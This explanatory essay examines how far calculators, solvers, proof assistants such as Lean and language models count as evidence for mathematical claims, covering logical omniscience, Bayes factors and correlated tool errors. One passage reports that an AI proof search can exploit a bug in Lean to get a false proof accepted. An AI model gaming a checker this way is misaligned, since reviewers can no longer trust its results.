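# Computer output as evidence about mathematical truth

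## The kinds of tools and what they report

A "report" here is whatever a computer tool returns about a mathematical question, such as a number on a calculator's display, a yes or no from a solver, a proof that a checking program has accepted, or a page of argument from a language model. Any report can be wrong, and a person who cannot redo the work has to decide how much to trust it. This problem is older than electronic computers. Tao (2024) recalls in *Machine assisted proof* that Legendre and Gauss guessed the Prime Number Theorem by studying tables that human "computers" had compiled, so their guess depended on the tables being mostly right. The theorem describes how primes (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide) become rarer as numbers get larger.

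The question is pressing in late 2026 because much new mathematics is written by machines and comes with computer output as evidence that it is correct. On 6 October the AI company OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) puts the model work at about three hours per result. Many people treated the problems as solved that day, before mathematicians could check the papers, and a sign error has since forced the retraction of three that had no Lean code, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

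### Axioms, theorems and proofs

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, for example, that every whole number has a next one. A proof starts from axioms or results already proved and ends with a new statement, called a theorem. Each step must follow from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose mixed with formulas, and they skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that people leave it to software. Tao gives the example of forming triples from three collections of objects, with one object from each. A mathematician does not care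 whether the triple pairs the first two objects and then adds the third, or pairs the last two and then adds the first. In most formal systems these are different things, and the proof needs extra lines to match them up.

Even a flawless formal proof shows only that the theorem follows from the axioms, and axioms can contradict each other. Hales recalls that a contradiction of this kind caused a crisis in mathematics after 1901, when Bertrand Russell found a paradox in the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. Mathematicians responded with more careful foundations, and Lean uses a descendant of one of them.

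We can compare the tools on a small claim, that 2^11 − 1, or 2047, is not prime. (2^11 means eleven 2s multiplied together.) According to *Mersenne Primes*, a history on the PrimePages website, many early writers believed that 2^n − 1 is prime whenever n is prime, until Hudalricus Regius showed in 1536 that 2047 = 23 × 89, which is by itself a complete proof that 2047 is not prime.

### Calculators, programs and computer algebra

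A calculator takes an arithmetic expression and returns its value. It displays 2047 for both 2^11 − 1 and 23 × 89, but it does not report whether 2047 is prime. The user infers from the two matching values that 2^11 − 1 is not prime.

A program is a list of instructions for a computer, so it can handle questions that a calculator has no key for. The simplest program for primes divides 2047 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a prime leaves no remainder, which happens at 23, the ninth it tries. If the program prints "23 × 89", a doubtful user can check the result with one multiplication, but if it prints only "not prime", the user has to run the search again.

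When the same program runs on 8191, which is 2^13 − 1, it tries all 24 primes up to 89 and finds no divisor. It can stop there because if 8191 were a product of two smaller numbers, one of them must be below 91. It then prints "prime". This time the user has no product to multiply, and the obvious check is to repeat the 24 divisions. The work needed to check a report therefore depends on the answer as well as on the tool.

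Faster programs do not search for divisors. The Lucas–Lehmer test, which works only for numbers of the form 2^p − 1 where p is an odd prime, starts from 4 and repeatedly squares the current value, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number under test. By a theorem, the last remainder is 0 exactly when the number is prime. For 2047, the program repeats these steps nine times and the last remainder is 1736, so 2047 is not prime, but the remainder does not reveal the factors. Accepting this result requires trusting both the theorem and the nine steps of arithmetic.

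Another quick method, the Miller–Rabin test, can give a wrong answer even when every step is carried out correctly. It raises a chosen number, the base, to a large power and checks the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. With base 2 and the number 2047, the power is 2^1023, and if 2047 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 2046. Since 2^11 is 2048, one more than 2047, it leaves remainder 1. Because 1023 is 93 × 11, 2^1023 also leaves remainder 1, and the test returns "probably prime". In fact, 2047 is the smallest odd non-prime that passes with base 2, though it fails with base 3.

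Computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica, Maple and SageMath, work with symbols as well as numbers. They can keep the square root of 2 exact instead of rounding it to 1.414, and they can rewrite x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1). Such a system returns 23 × 89 when asked to factor 2047, which can be checked by multiplying. If it is asked only whether 2047 is prime, it returns "false", which is correct but much less useful to someone who wants to check the answer.

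### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and searches for values that make the whole formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is satisfiable because it is true when A is false and B is true, while "A and not A" is unsatisfiable because no value of A makes it true.

Multiplication can be put in this form, though a little awkwardly. Each binary digit of the two unknown factors is 0 or 1, so it can be treated as a true-or-false variable. The conditions on these variables spell out long multiplication, require both factors to be larger than 1, and require the product to be 11111111111, which is 2047 in binary. The solver returns "satisfiable" and values for the variables that give the factors 10111 and 1011001. These are 23 and 89, which anyone can check by multiplying.

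If 8191 replaces 2047, the solver answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no setting works. It has no setting to show, but it can write out a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simpler program, called a checker, confirm the answer without repeating the search. Heule (2018) reports in *Brute trust* that the international SAT competitions have required certificates for such answers since 2013, and count an answer of "no solution" as correct only if its certificate can be checked.

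Certificates can be very large. A few runs in the 2014 competition produced proofs of over 100 gigabytes, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*. Tao describes a larger case. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof that they cannot took four years of processor time and filled 200 terabytes, later compressed to 68 gigabytes. A program can check this proof, although no person will read it.

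An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver adds built-in knowledge of subjects such as arithmetic, so the user no longer has to translate everything into true and false. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) compares these solvers to much more powerful calculators and begins with a school puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. The user types in the two equations, and the solver returns "sat" with the ages 18 for Alice and 14 for Bob. If the user asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2047, the solver returns "sat" with 23 and 89.

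An SMT solver can also show that a claim must be true, if the user enters the claim's negation and the solver answers "unsat". For example, to establish that 23 is the smallest factor of 2047 apart from 1, the user asks for a factor from 2 to 22. Some solvers can support an "unsat" answer with a proof that other software can check. A solver gives a third possible answer, "unknown", when its methods do not cover the problem or it runs out of time or memory. This answer is not evidence that the claim is false.

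### Proof assistants

A proof assistant takes a formal statement (the theorem written in the assistant's own language) and a formal proof of it, and either accepts the proof or reports an error. A small part of the software, the kernel, determines whether the proof is accepted. Lean, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

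For the running example, a user might write in Lean that 2^11 − 1 is not prime, followed by a proof that supplies the factors 23 and 89 and has Lean confirm the multiplication. If Lean finds no errors, two blue check marks appear beside the theorem, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes. If the user changes 89 to 87, an error appears instead. The check marks mean only that this proof establishes this statement. The meaning of "prime" depends on a definition, usually one from Lean's shared library, mathlib, which Hales says has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

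Checking a formal proof takes no ingenuity and usually far less work than writing one. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. But checking can still require a powerful computer. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is larger than 2. The proof runs to 13 million lines, which Anthropic's system generated in 11 days. When Buzzard tried to check it, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

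### Language models

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. The user can ask in ordinary words whether 2^11 − 1 is prime, and the answer also comes in ordinary words. It may be "No, because 2047 = 23 × 89", which is as easy to check as the same factors from any other tool. It could also be a paragraph explaining that 2047 is prime because 11 is, which would read as smoothly as a correct explanation. A strong model of 2026 is unlikely to make that mistake, but the format doesn't rule it out.

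The difference from the other tools matters more with longer arguments. No program can simply run a prose proof and accept or reject it. Somebody has to follow each step and fill in what the text leaves out, which may take an expert weeks for a research paper. In 2024 Tao suggested using proof assistants to filter out the plausible nonsense that language models were then notorious for, and using the models for the tedious work of writing formal proofs. This is now ordinary practice. A model reads a paper and writes the formal proof, which Hales calls autoformalization. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) describes a group of mathematicians in which more than a dozen have put their own papers through Lean this way. Taylor found that the ten or so hours he attended of one Lean course were enough preparation to check that the models had formalized his papers correctly.

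A report on a new theorem now often consists of a prose paper, a file of Lean code, and the result of checking that code in Lean. The parts can differ in quality, and a successful check supports the paper only to the extent that the code matches it.

### Three ways a report can mislead

A report can mislead because someone asked the tool the wrong question, because the tool ran incorrectly, or because someone chose or shaped the report to persuade.

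A user can easily ask a tool the wrong question and get a correct answer to it. In the programming language Python, the symbol ^ compares the binary digits of two numbers instead of raising one to the power of the other. Python also does subtraction first, so a user who types 2^11-1 gets 8. No error message appears, and 8 is correct for what the user typed. The puzzle about Alice and Bob provides a subtler example. Barrett and colleagues invite the reader to change 22 years to 20, and the solver then returns "unsat", because no whole numbers fit. But Bob could be 13⅓ and Alice 16⅔, so a user who wanted to know whether the story is possible, and who had declared the ages to be whole numbers out of habit, would wrongly conclude that it isn't. Proof assistants have the same problem. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the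 statement the user intended.

A tool can also give a wrong answer to the right question. Tao's list of causes includes rounding errors, bugs in the code, inaccurate input data and flaws in the compiler, the program that turns the code people write into machine instructions. Proof assistants have bugs too. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recounts that in July 2026 Lean and a second checker both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers.

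Someone can mislead a reader with output from a program that works correctly. Suppose they want to revive the old belief that 2^n − 1 is prime whenever n is prime. They run the program for n = 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17 and 19, and it correctly prints "prime" each time, but they leave out n = 11, which gives the composite number 2047. Or suppose they want to pass off 2047 itself as prime. They show that it passes the Miller–Rabin test with base 2 and leave out base 3, which would show that it is composite. Rerunning either computation gives the same result and doesn't reveal the omission, so it is more useful to find out what else the person ran or could have run.

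The Lean Language Reference makes a related distinction between honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, presumably because a system searching for anything Lean will accept can find a flaw in Lean instead of a proof, even if no human meant to deceive anyone.

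## How a reasoner can be uncertain of a mathematical fact

Ruth multiplies 738 by 467 on paper and gets 344,646. She knows she sometimes forgets to carry a digit, so she is about 90% sure of the answer. Then she checks it on a calculator, gets 344,646 again, and is now almost certain.

This seems ordinary, but standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner is already certain of every logical truth. Under this assumption, called logical omniscience, Ruth should have been 100% sure of the product before she picked up a pencil, and no report could have made her more confident.

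### The axiom behind the problem

Probability theory rests on three axioms. No probability is below 0. A statement that must be true has probability 1, or 100%. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The second axiom causes the trouble, because a statement "must be true" in its sense if it holds in every possible case, whether or not anyone has noticed. Correct multiplications hold in every possible case, so they all get probability 1, and by the third axiom every wrong product gets 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a strange consequence. Under the axioms, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every other truth of arithmetic, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of a remote digit of π, or of Ruth's product, as of 1 + 1 = 2.

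The calculator's display then can't change Ruth's probability that the product is 344,646. To update on the display, she would divide the probability that the display reads 344,646 and the product is 344,646 by the probability that the display reads 344,646. If the product is certain, these two numbers are equal and the result is 1, as before. The Bayes factor (how many times more likely the display is if her answer is right than if it is wrong) is undefined, because finding the probability of the display given a wrong answer means dividing by the probability that her answer is wrong, which is zero.

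The traditional argument for keeping the axiom, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is based on betting. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that the product is 344,646, and will therefore sell for 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is. Anyone who knows that it is can buy the ticket and make 10 cents at no risk. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and the argument is that a rational person never accepts one. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells saw the weakness in this, that the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Ruth loses because she knows less than the buyer. People lose bets on horses for the same reason, and nobody thinks a rational person must know which horse will win.

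The two cases differ because Ruth could have worked out the product without any new information about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty logical, and uncertainty about things like coin tosses empirical. Ruth has both kinds, since she is unsure of the product and of whether she pressed the right keys.

### Hacking, Good and Gaifman

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the most direct fix to the theory of personal probability in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). He was responding to the statistician Leonard Savage, who had pointed out that the theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

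Hacking replaced "possible" with "possible as far as this person knows". A person then has to give a truth probability 1 only if they know it. The probability that one or the other of two statements is true has to equal the sum of their probabilities only if the person knows that the statements can't both be true. Hacking also denied that people know everything that follows from what they know. Someone can know one fact and know that it implies a second, yet not know the second because they never drew the inference.

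Before Ruth starts, she can see that the product lies between 280,000 (700 × 400) and 400,000 (800 × 500), and that it ends in 6, because 8 × 7 is 56. That leaves 12,000 candidates, all possible as far as she knows. She knows that a multiplication has only one answer, so her probabilities for the candidates must add up to 100%. Her work on paper moves most of the probability to 344,646, and the calculator moves most of what is left. Because wrong products have probabilities above zero, the usual rule for updating works again.

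Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the laws until a person has proved the connection doesn't tell her what probabilities to have before then. Under Hacking's rules, Ruth could be 90% confident after her work on paper, or just as acceptably 5%.

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950, and later called a probability that can change through thinking alone a "dynamic probability". His favourite illustration was chess. With perfect play, any position is already a win, a loss or a draw, but a player who has looked three moves ahead can reasonably give different odds from one who has looked ten. Similarly, Ruth might go from 90% to 97% by adding up her columns a second time. Good also thought that a rational person weighs the benefit of further thought against the time and effort it takes. Ruth can stop at 90% if she is only estimating how many tiles to order.

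The logician Haim Gaifman builds a reasoner's limits into the mathematics in "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004). His reasoner assigns probabilities only to a finite stock of sentences, and the probabilities have to respect only proofs made up entirely of those sentences. Suppose Ruth's stock contains the statement about the final product but not the three lines of her long multiplication (5,166, then 44,280, then 295,200). The stock then contains no complete proof of the product, so she may be unsure of it. Once she adds those lines and the steps that connect them, the stock contains a proof, and she has to give the statement a probability of 100%. Ruth is still omniscient in a sense, but only within her stock, whose size reflects how much work she can do. This is more precise than Hacking's appeal to what a person knows, although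 someone has to decide which sentences belong in the stock. It also makes Ruth certain too early, since a real person with the whole calculation in front of her can still suspect a slip.

Another repair came from a puzzle in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein found that general relativity accounted for it, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But on the standard account, evidence that is already known cannot raise anyone's confidence in a theory. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber proposed that the physicists' confidence rose because they learned that the theory implies the anomaly. He therefore let statements of the form "A implies B" have probabilities between 0 and 1. Ruth can then be 90% sure that the rules of arithmetic imply her answer, and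 the calculator's output can raise that figure. Garber's reasoner is still certain of all the simple truths that depend only on words like "and", "or" and "not".

### Logical induction

These proposals allow uncertainty about mathematics, but they place few constraints on how that uncertainty should change as a reasoner thinks for longer. Garrabrant and four colleagues developed logical induction to try to describe what good changes look like.

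Probabilities can be treated as prices in a market that sells a ticket for every mathematical statement. The ticket for Ruth's product pays $1 if 738 × 467 is 344,646 and nothing if it isn't. If the ticket's price on day 5 is 90 cents, the reasoner who runs the market is 90% sure of the product that day. The reasoner must buy and sell at the listed prices. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and adds them to a public list.

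Traders look at the history of prices and place orders. If the ticket for Ruth's product stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one every day. Once the equation appeared on the list, each new ticket would cost 50 cents and be worth $1, so the trader's profits would grow without limit although the trader had risked only a fixed amount. In the paper's terms, this trader exploits the market. More exactly, the trader's tickets can be valued each day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

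The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books, and it answers Eells's objection. A buyer who knows Ruth's product can still make 10 cents from her, but the criterion rules out a method that keeps making money forever.

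It isn't obvious that any computable set of prices could meet this standard, because prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents the ticket pays $1 and everyone wants to buy, while at 50 cents it pays nothing and everyone wants to sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit.

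The criterion implies that every price converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of every provable statement approaches $1, that of every refutable one approaches $0, and in the limit the prices together satisfy the laws of probability. Logical omniscience therefore returns, but only in this limit, which would take an infinite amount of thinking to reach.

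The reasoner also learns patterns long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program writes out an endless series of provable statements whose proofs get longer and longer. For all large enough n, the market gives the nth statement a price close to $1 by day n, even if its proof will not appear on the list for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. Most people trust calculators for a similar reason. Where there is no pattern to find, the market uses frequencies, so if the far digits of π are hard to predict, it gives about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7.

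But Ruth can't use any of this to decide how sure to be on a particular afternoon. The guarantees hold "from some day onwards", with no limit on how far off that day is. A market could price Ruth's ticket at 3 cents for the first million days and still meet the criterion, because changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it does. A better design can't fix this completely. Suppose a program could calculate, for every statement and every threshold below $1, a day by which the statement's price would exceed that threshold if the statement were provable. Then a computer could determine whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses a deadline. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every statement. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately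 impractical".

### What the calculator's answer is evidence of

The repairs let a calculator change Ruth's mind, but they don't settle what she learns from it. Suppose she correctly gets 344,646 on paper, then types 457 instead of 467 into the calculator without noticing. The calculator displays 337,266. How sure should she be of 344,646 now?

Ruth's working on paper is still a proof after the display lights up. So perhaps the display is only evidence that she may have made a mistake, and has no bearing on the product. Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who saw someone close up and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It seems that the witness should doubt the identification, but it is hard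 to say what justifies discarding the evidence of having seen the person.

Some philosophers hold that an ideal reasoner in Ruth's position would stay certain. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that it is always irrational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. His premise is that akrasia, holding a belief while also believing that one rationally shouldn't hold it, is irrational. Applied to Ruth, the argument is roughly that her working requires her to believe 344,646. Suppose the display could make it rational for her to think that her working doesn't support this answer. If she kept her belief, she would be akratic, and if she dropped it, she would be ignoring what her working requires. Either way she would be irrational, so the display can't make the mistaken thought rational. An earlier draft, *In Defense of Right Reason* (2012), uses the same conclusion to defend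 logical omniscience and to argue that when two equally able people disagree, the one who reasoned correctly should not revise their belief.

Smithies (2015) reaches a similar position in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*. He argues that the justification for a belief about logic comes from the logical facts themselves, not from anyone's experience or reasoning. Experience can only enable a person to use that justification or prevent them from using it. On this view, the wrong display might leave Ruth unable to hold her belief reasonably, but the justification for 344,646 would be as strong as before.

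This requirement may sound too demanding for human beings, but *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* argues that everyday judgments about who is being rational support it. There is a good case for this. Someone who understands the question and doubts that 2 × 3 is 6 has made a mistake in reasoning. The product 738 × 467 follows from the same rules in more steps. How many steps a person can manage depends on memory and patience, and it's hard to see why that should affect what the rules support.

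*Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) starts the opposing case by asking what an ideal agent should believe about her own perfection. She might be flawless and still not be sure of it. Suppose that Ruth has never made an arithmetical error, and a doctor tells her that a medicine she took this morning makes most people forget to carry digits while they feel perfectly alert. In fact it had no effect on her. If she stays 100% sure that her answer, 344,646, is correct, she must either be certain that the medicine didn't work, against good medical evidence, or think that her answer would be correct even if it had. Neither is reasonable, because a person whom the medicine had affected would feel just as confident in her working. Christensen concludes that rational ideals can conflict, so an agent who takes evidence of her own errors seriously may have to give up some of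 the coherence that probability theory requires.

The two sides disagree mainly about akrasia and about whether the doctor's warning changes what Ruth's evidence supports overall. *Rational Reflection* (Christensen 2010) starts from the idea that justified doubts about whether a belief is justified can take away its justification. If so, Titelbaum is wrong to assume that Ruth's working still requires the belief after the warning. Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* goes further and argues that there are good reasons to doubt the principles that forbid akratic beliefs. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues more simply against Titelbaum that rational people can have false beliefs about any other subject, so it would be surprising if rationality were the one exception.

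Smithies can reply that the medicine disables Ruth but leaves the justification intact. But then the ideal Ruth, who isn't disabled, would have to think something like "I am probably impaired, and luckily I got this one right", which is hardly good judgment. Christensen has the stronger argument, at least for any reasoner who can get evidence about her own reliability.

The philosopher Schwarz points out that an ideally rational agent has no use for reasoning, because she already knows whatever follows from what she knows. She would have no use for a calculator either. Schwarz also describes how an ordinary person can learn about her own reliability. If her proofs keep leading to conclusions that she already knew on other grounds, she can infer that she is good at that kind of proof. Ruth could test her multiplication in the same way, by comparing fifty of her products with a calculator's.

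A calculator's answer can be evidence of that, but it can't be evidence of that alone. Suppose Ruth goes straight to the calculator, so that she has no reasoning of her own to doubt and 12,000 candidates are still open to her. When she reads the display, she goes from almost no belief that the product is 344,646 to near certainty. It is more natural to say that the display is evidence about the product, much as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature, than that it merely enables her to use a justification that was already there, since she hasn't followed any of the multiplication. The philosopher Tyler Burge has argued, however, that relying on such a source need not make a mathematical belief depend on observation for its justification.

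## Calculating how far a report should move belief

Ruth was 90% sure of her multiplication, and almost certain once the calculator agreed with it. Bayes' rule can put a number on "almost certain". It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Ruth's 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1, and 50% is the same as 1 to 1, or even odds. The rule takes one multiplication:

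odds after the report = odds before the report × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor, as before, is how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime codebreaking paper that stayed secret for decades, calls this the "factor principle" and illustrates it with a man who died in his bed. Suppose that 1 man in 5 dies of heart failure, and that two-thirds of those men die in bed, against a quarter of other men. The odds of heart failure start at 1 to 4. The Bayes factor is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, so the odds rise to 2 to 3, which is 40%. (Turing adds that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

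### The two error rates of a yes-or-no tool

A tool that answers yes or no can go wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is how often it returns no when the right answer is yes, and its false-alarm rate is how often it returns yes when the right answer is no. These two rates give the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor of a yes = (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate

Suppose a tool returns yes for 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones. Given 10,000 true claims and 10,000 false ones, it would return yes for 9,900 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones. A person who started at even odds and sees a yes should therefore move to odds of 99 to 1 that the claim is true.

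A program's overall accuracy isn't enough to calculate how far its output should move belief. A program that prints "not prime" for every number below a million is right 92% of the time, but its output has a Bayes factor of 1 because it prints the same thing whether or not the number is prime. In the Miller–Rabin test, every prime passes, and a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time if the user picks the base at random. A result of "probably prime" therefore has a Bayes factor of at least 4, while "not prime" proves that the number isn't prime, provided that the computer ran the test correctly.

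The rates also have to come from questions like the one asked. Suppose a tool errs on 1% of all the questions people give it, but 90% of those questions are easy, and it errs on only 0.1% of the easy ones. Then it errs on 9.1% of the hard ones, so its yes to a hard question has a Bayes factor of about 10, rather than the 99 implied by the overall error rate. Any average can differ from the rate for a subgroup in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example that 0.87% of Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, but 8.2% of those aged 75 or over did.

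Sometimes the tool provides a clue about which group a question belongs to. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) is a volunteer project that looks for primes of the form 2^p − 1, and for many years it relied on the Lucas–Lehmer test. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, about 1.5% of these runs gave a wrong result when the software logged no serious error, and about 50% did when it logged one. The odds that a result is right are therefore about 66 to 1 if no serious error was logged and about 1 to 1 if one was.

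### When two tools agree

Now suppose a second tool, also wrong 1% of the time, checks the same claims independently, meaning that a mistake by one tool doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The second tool returns yes for 9,801 of the 9,900 true claims that got a yes from the first, and for 1 of the 100 false claims that did. Two yeses turn even odds into 9,801 to 1, which is 99 × 99.

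Real tools often have something in common, such as a library of arithmetic routines or a formula from the same textbook. Suppose that in 1 case in 1,000 a common fault makes both tools wrong. Among the 10,000 false claims, 10 get two yeses because of the fault and 1 more does because of independent errors. Among the 10,000 true claims, about 9,791 still get two yeses. The odds are now 9,791 to 11, or about 890 to 1, which is less than a tenth of what they were without the common fault.

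More tools with the same fault barely help. A third raises the odds to about 968 to 1, and a fourth lowers them slightly, to about 960 to 1. By then nearly all the false yeses come from the fault, and another tool with the same fault can't catch them. Each extra tool also has a 1% chance of answering no to a true claim, which makes a unanimous yes less likely even when the claim is true. A hundred unanimous tools would give odds of only about 366 to 1. If the fault were the tools' only source of error, the odds still could not go above 999 to 1.

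Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, found a stronger version of this effect in a model of police line-ups. In the model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but 1 line-up in 100 is biased, and then witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. Starting from even odds, confidence in his guilt peaks below 95%, at three unanimous witnesses, and falls as more witnesses agree. In an unbiased line-up, ten witnesses would rarely all pick the suspect even if he were guilty, so ten out of ten suggests that the line-up was biased. Computer tools are usually much more accurate than witnesses, so for them the fall is slower.

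The ceiling matters even when the common fault is extremely rare. Each repeat of the Miller–Rabin test with new random bases multiplies the Bayes factor by at least 4, so a non-prime should have at most one chance in 2^128 of passing 64 repeats. But all the repeats run on the same computer. Gunn and colleagues found that, in the machine code of a simple prime-testing program, the instructions for returning "prime" and "not prime" differed by a single binary digit. From data on memory errors, they estimated a 2.6 in 10 trillion chance that such a digit flips while the program sits in ordinary memory for a month. That is more than 2^80 times the risk calculated from the test alone. After about 21 repeats, an ordinary false pass is already less likely than this flip, so the other 43 add almost nothing. Error-correcting memory removes most of this risk.

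### When two tools agree on a number

Agreement between two tools is much stronger evidence when the answer is a number than when it is yes or no, because two wrong numbers usually differ, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

Suppose two independent tools each err 1% of the time, and each error is equally likely to be any of 1,000 wrong values. Out of 10 million questions, we expect both tools to be right on 9,801,000 and both to be wrong on 1,000. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 1 time in 1,000, so we expect them to agree on a wrong answer only once. When they agree, the odds that they are right are about 9.8 million to 1.

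The odds form gives the same result. If nobody had a reason to favour any of the 1,001 possible values, each started at odds of 1 to 1,000. A tool returns a given value 99% of the time if that value is correct and 0.001% of the time if it isn't, so each report has a Bayes factor of 99,000. The first report raises the reported value's odds to 99 to 1, and the second raises them to 9.8 million to 1.

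This calculation assumes that wrong answers are scattered, but often they aren't. People can make the same mistakes, such as dropping a minus sign or forgetting to halve something, whether they work by hand or write a program. If half of all errors led to the same wrong value, agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only about 39,000 to 1 on average.

A fault shared by both tools lowers the odds much more. If it makes them return the same wrong number in 1 case in 1,000, the 10 million questions contain about 10,000 false agreements instead of 1, and the odds fall to about 980 to 1. The ceiling is then almost the same as for a yes-or-no answer, because the low chance of an accidental match doesn't matter when the fault itself causes the match. The ceiling is higher only if the fault tends to affect the tools differently. If only one in ten of these shared failures produced the same number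 in both tools, agreement would be worth about 9,800 to 1.

For years, GIMPS accepted a Lucas–Lehmer result when two runs gave the same last 64 binary digits of the final remainder. Those digits can take about 18 quintillion values. To guard against bugs, the software also shifted the starting number's digits by a random amount, so the two runs worked on completely different data. GIMPS considered it nearly impossible for a bug to produce the same 64 digits twice under these conditions.

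But it has happened at least once. GIMPS's record for one number lists two runs of the same program, with different shifts, that returned the same 64 digits, and both were wrong. Six other runs agree on a different value. One of those six used the same program without a shift, which suggests that the code for handling shifts was at fault, although the record doesn't list a cause.

### How often separately written programs fail together

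The example's figure of 1 in 1,000 for a common fault is hypothetical. Engineers have tried to measure the real figure because some aircraft, railways and nuclear plants rely on "N-version programming". In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the outputs against those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the other 21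 were each right more than 99% of the time.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently. A program's average accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of how well it checks another program. Program 3 failed on only 0.23% of all tests, but it failed on 94 of the 97 tests that program 25, written at the other university, also failed. If someone had used program 3 to check program 25, it would have given the right answer on only about 3% of the tests where program 25 was wrong.

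The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

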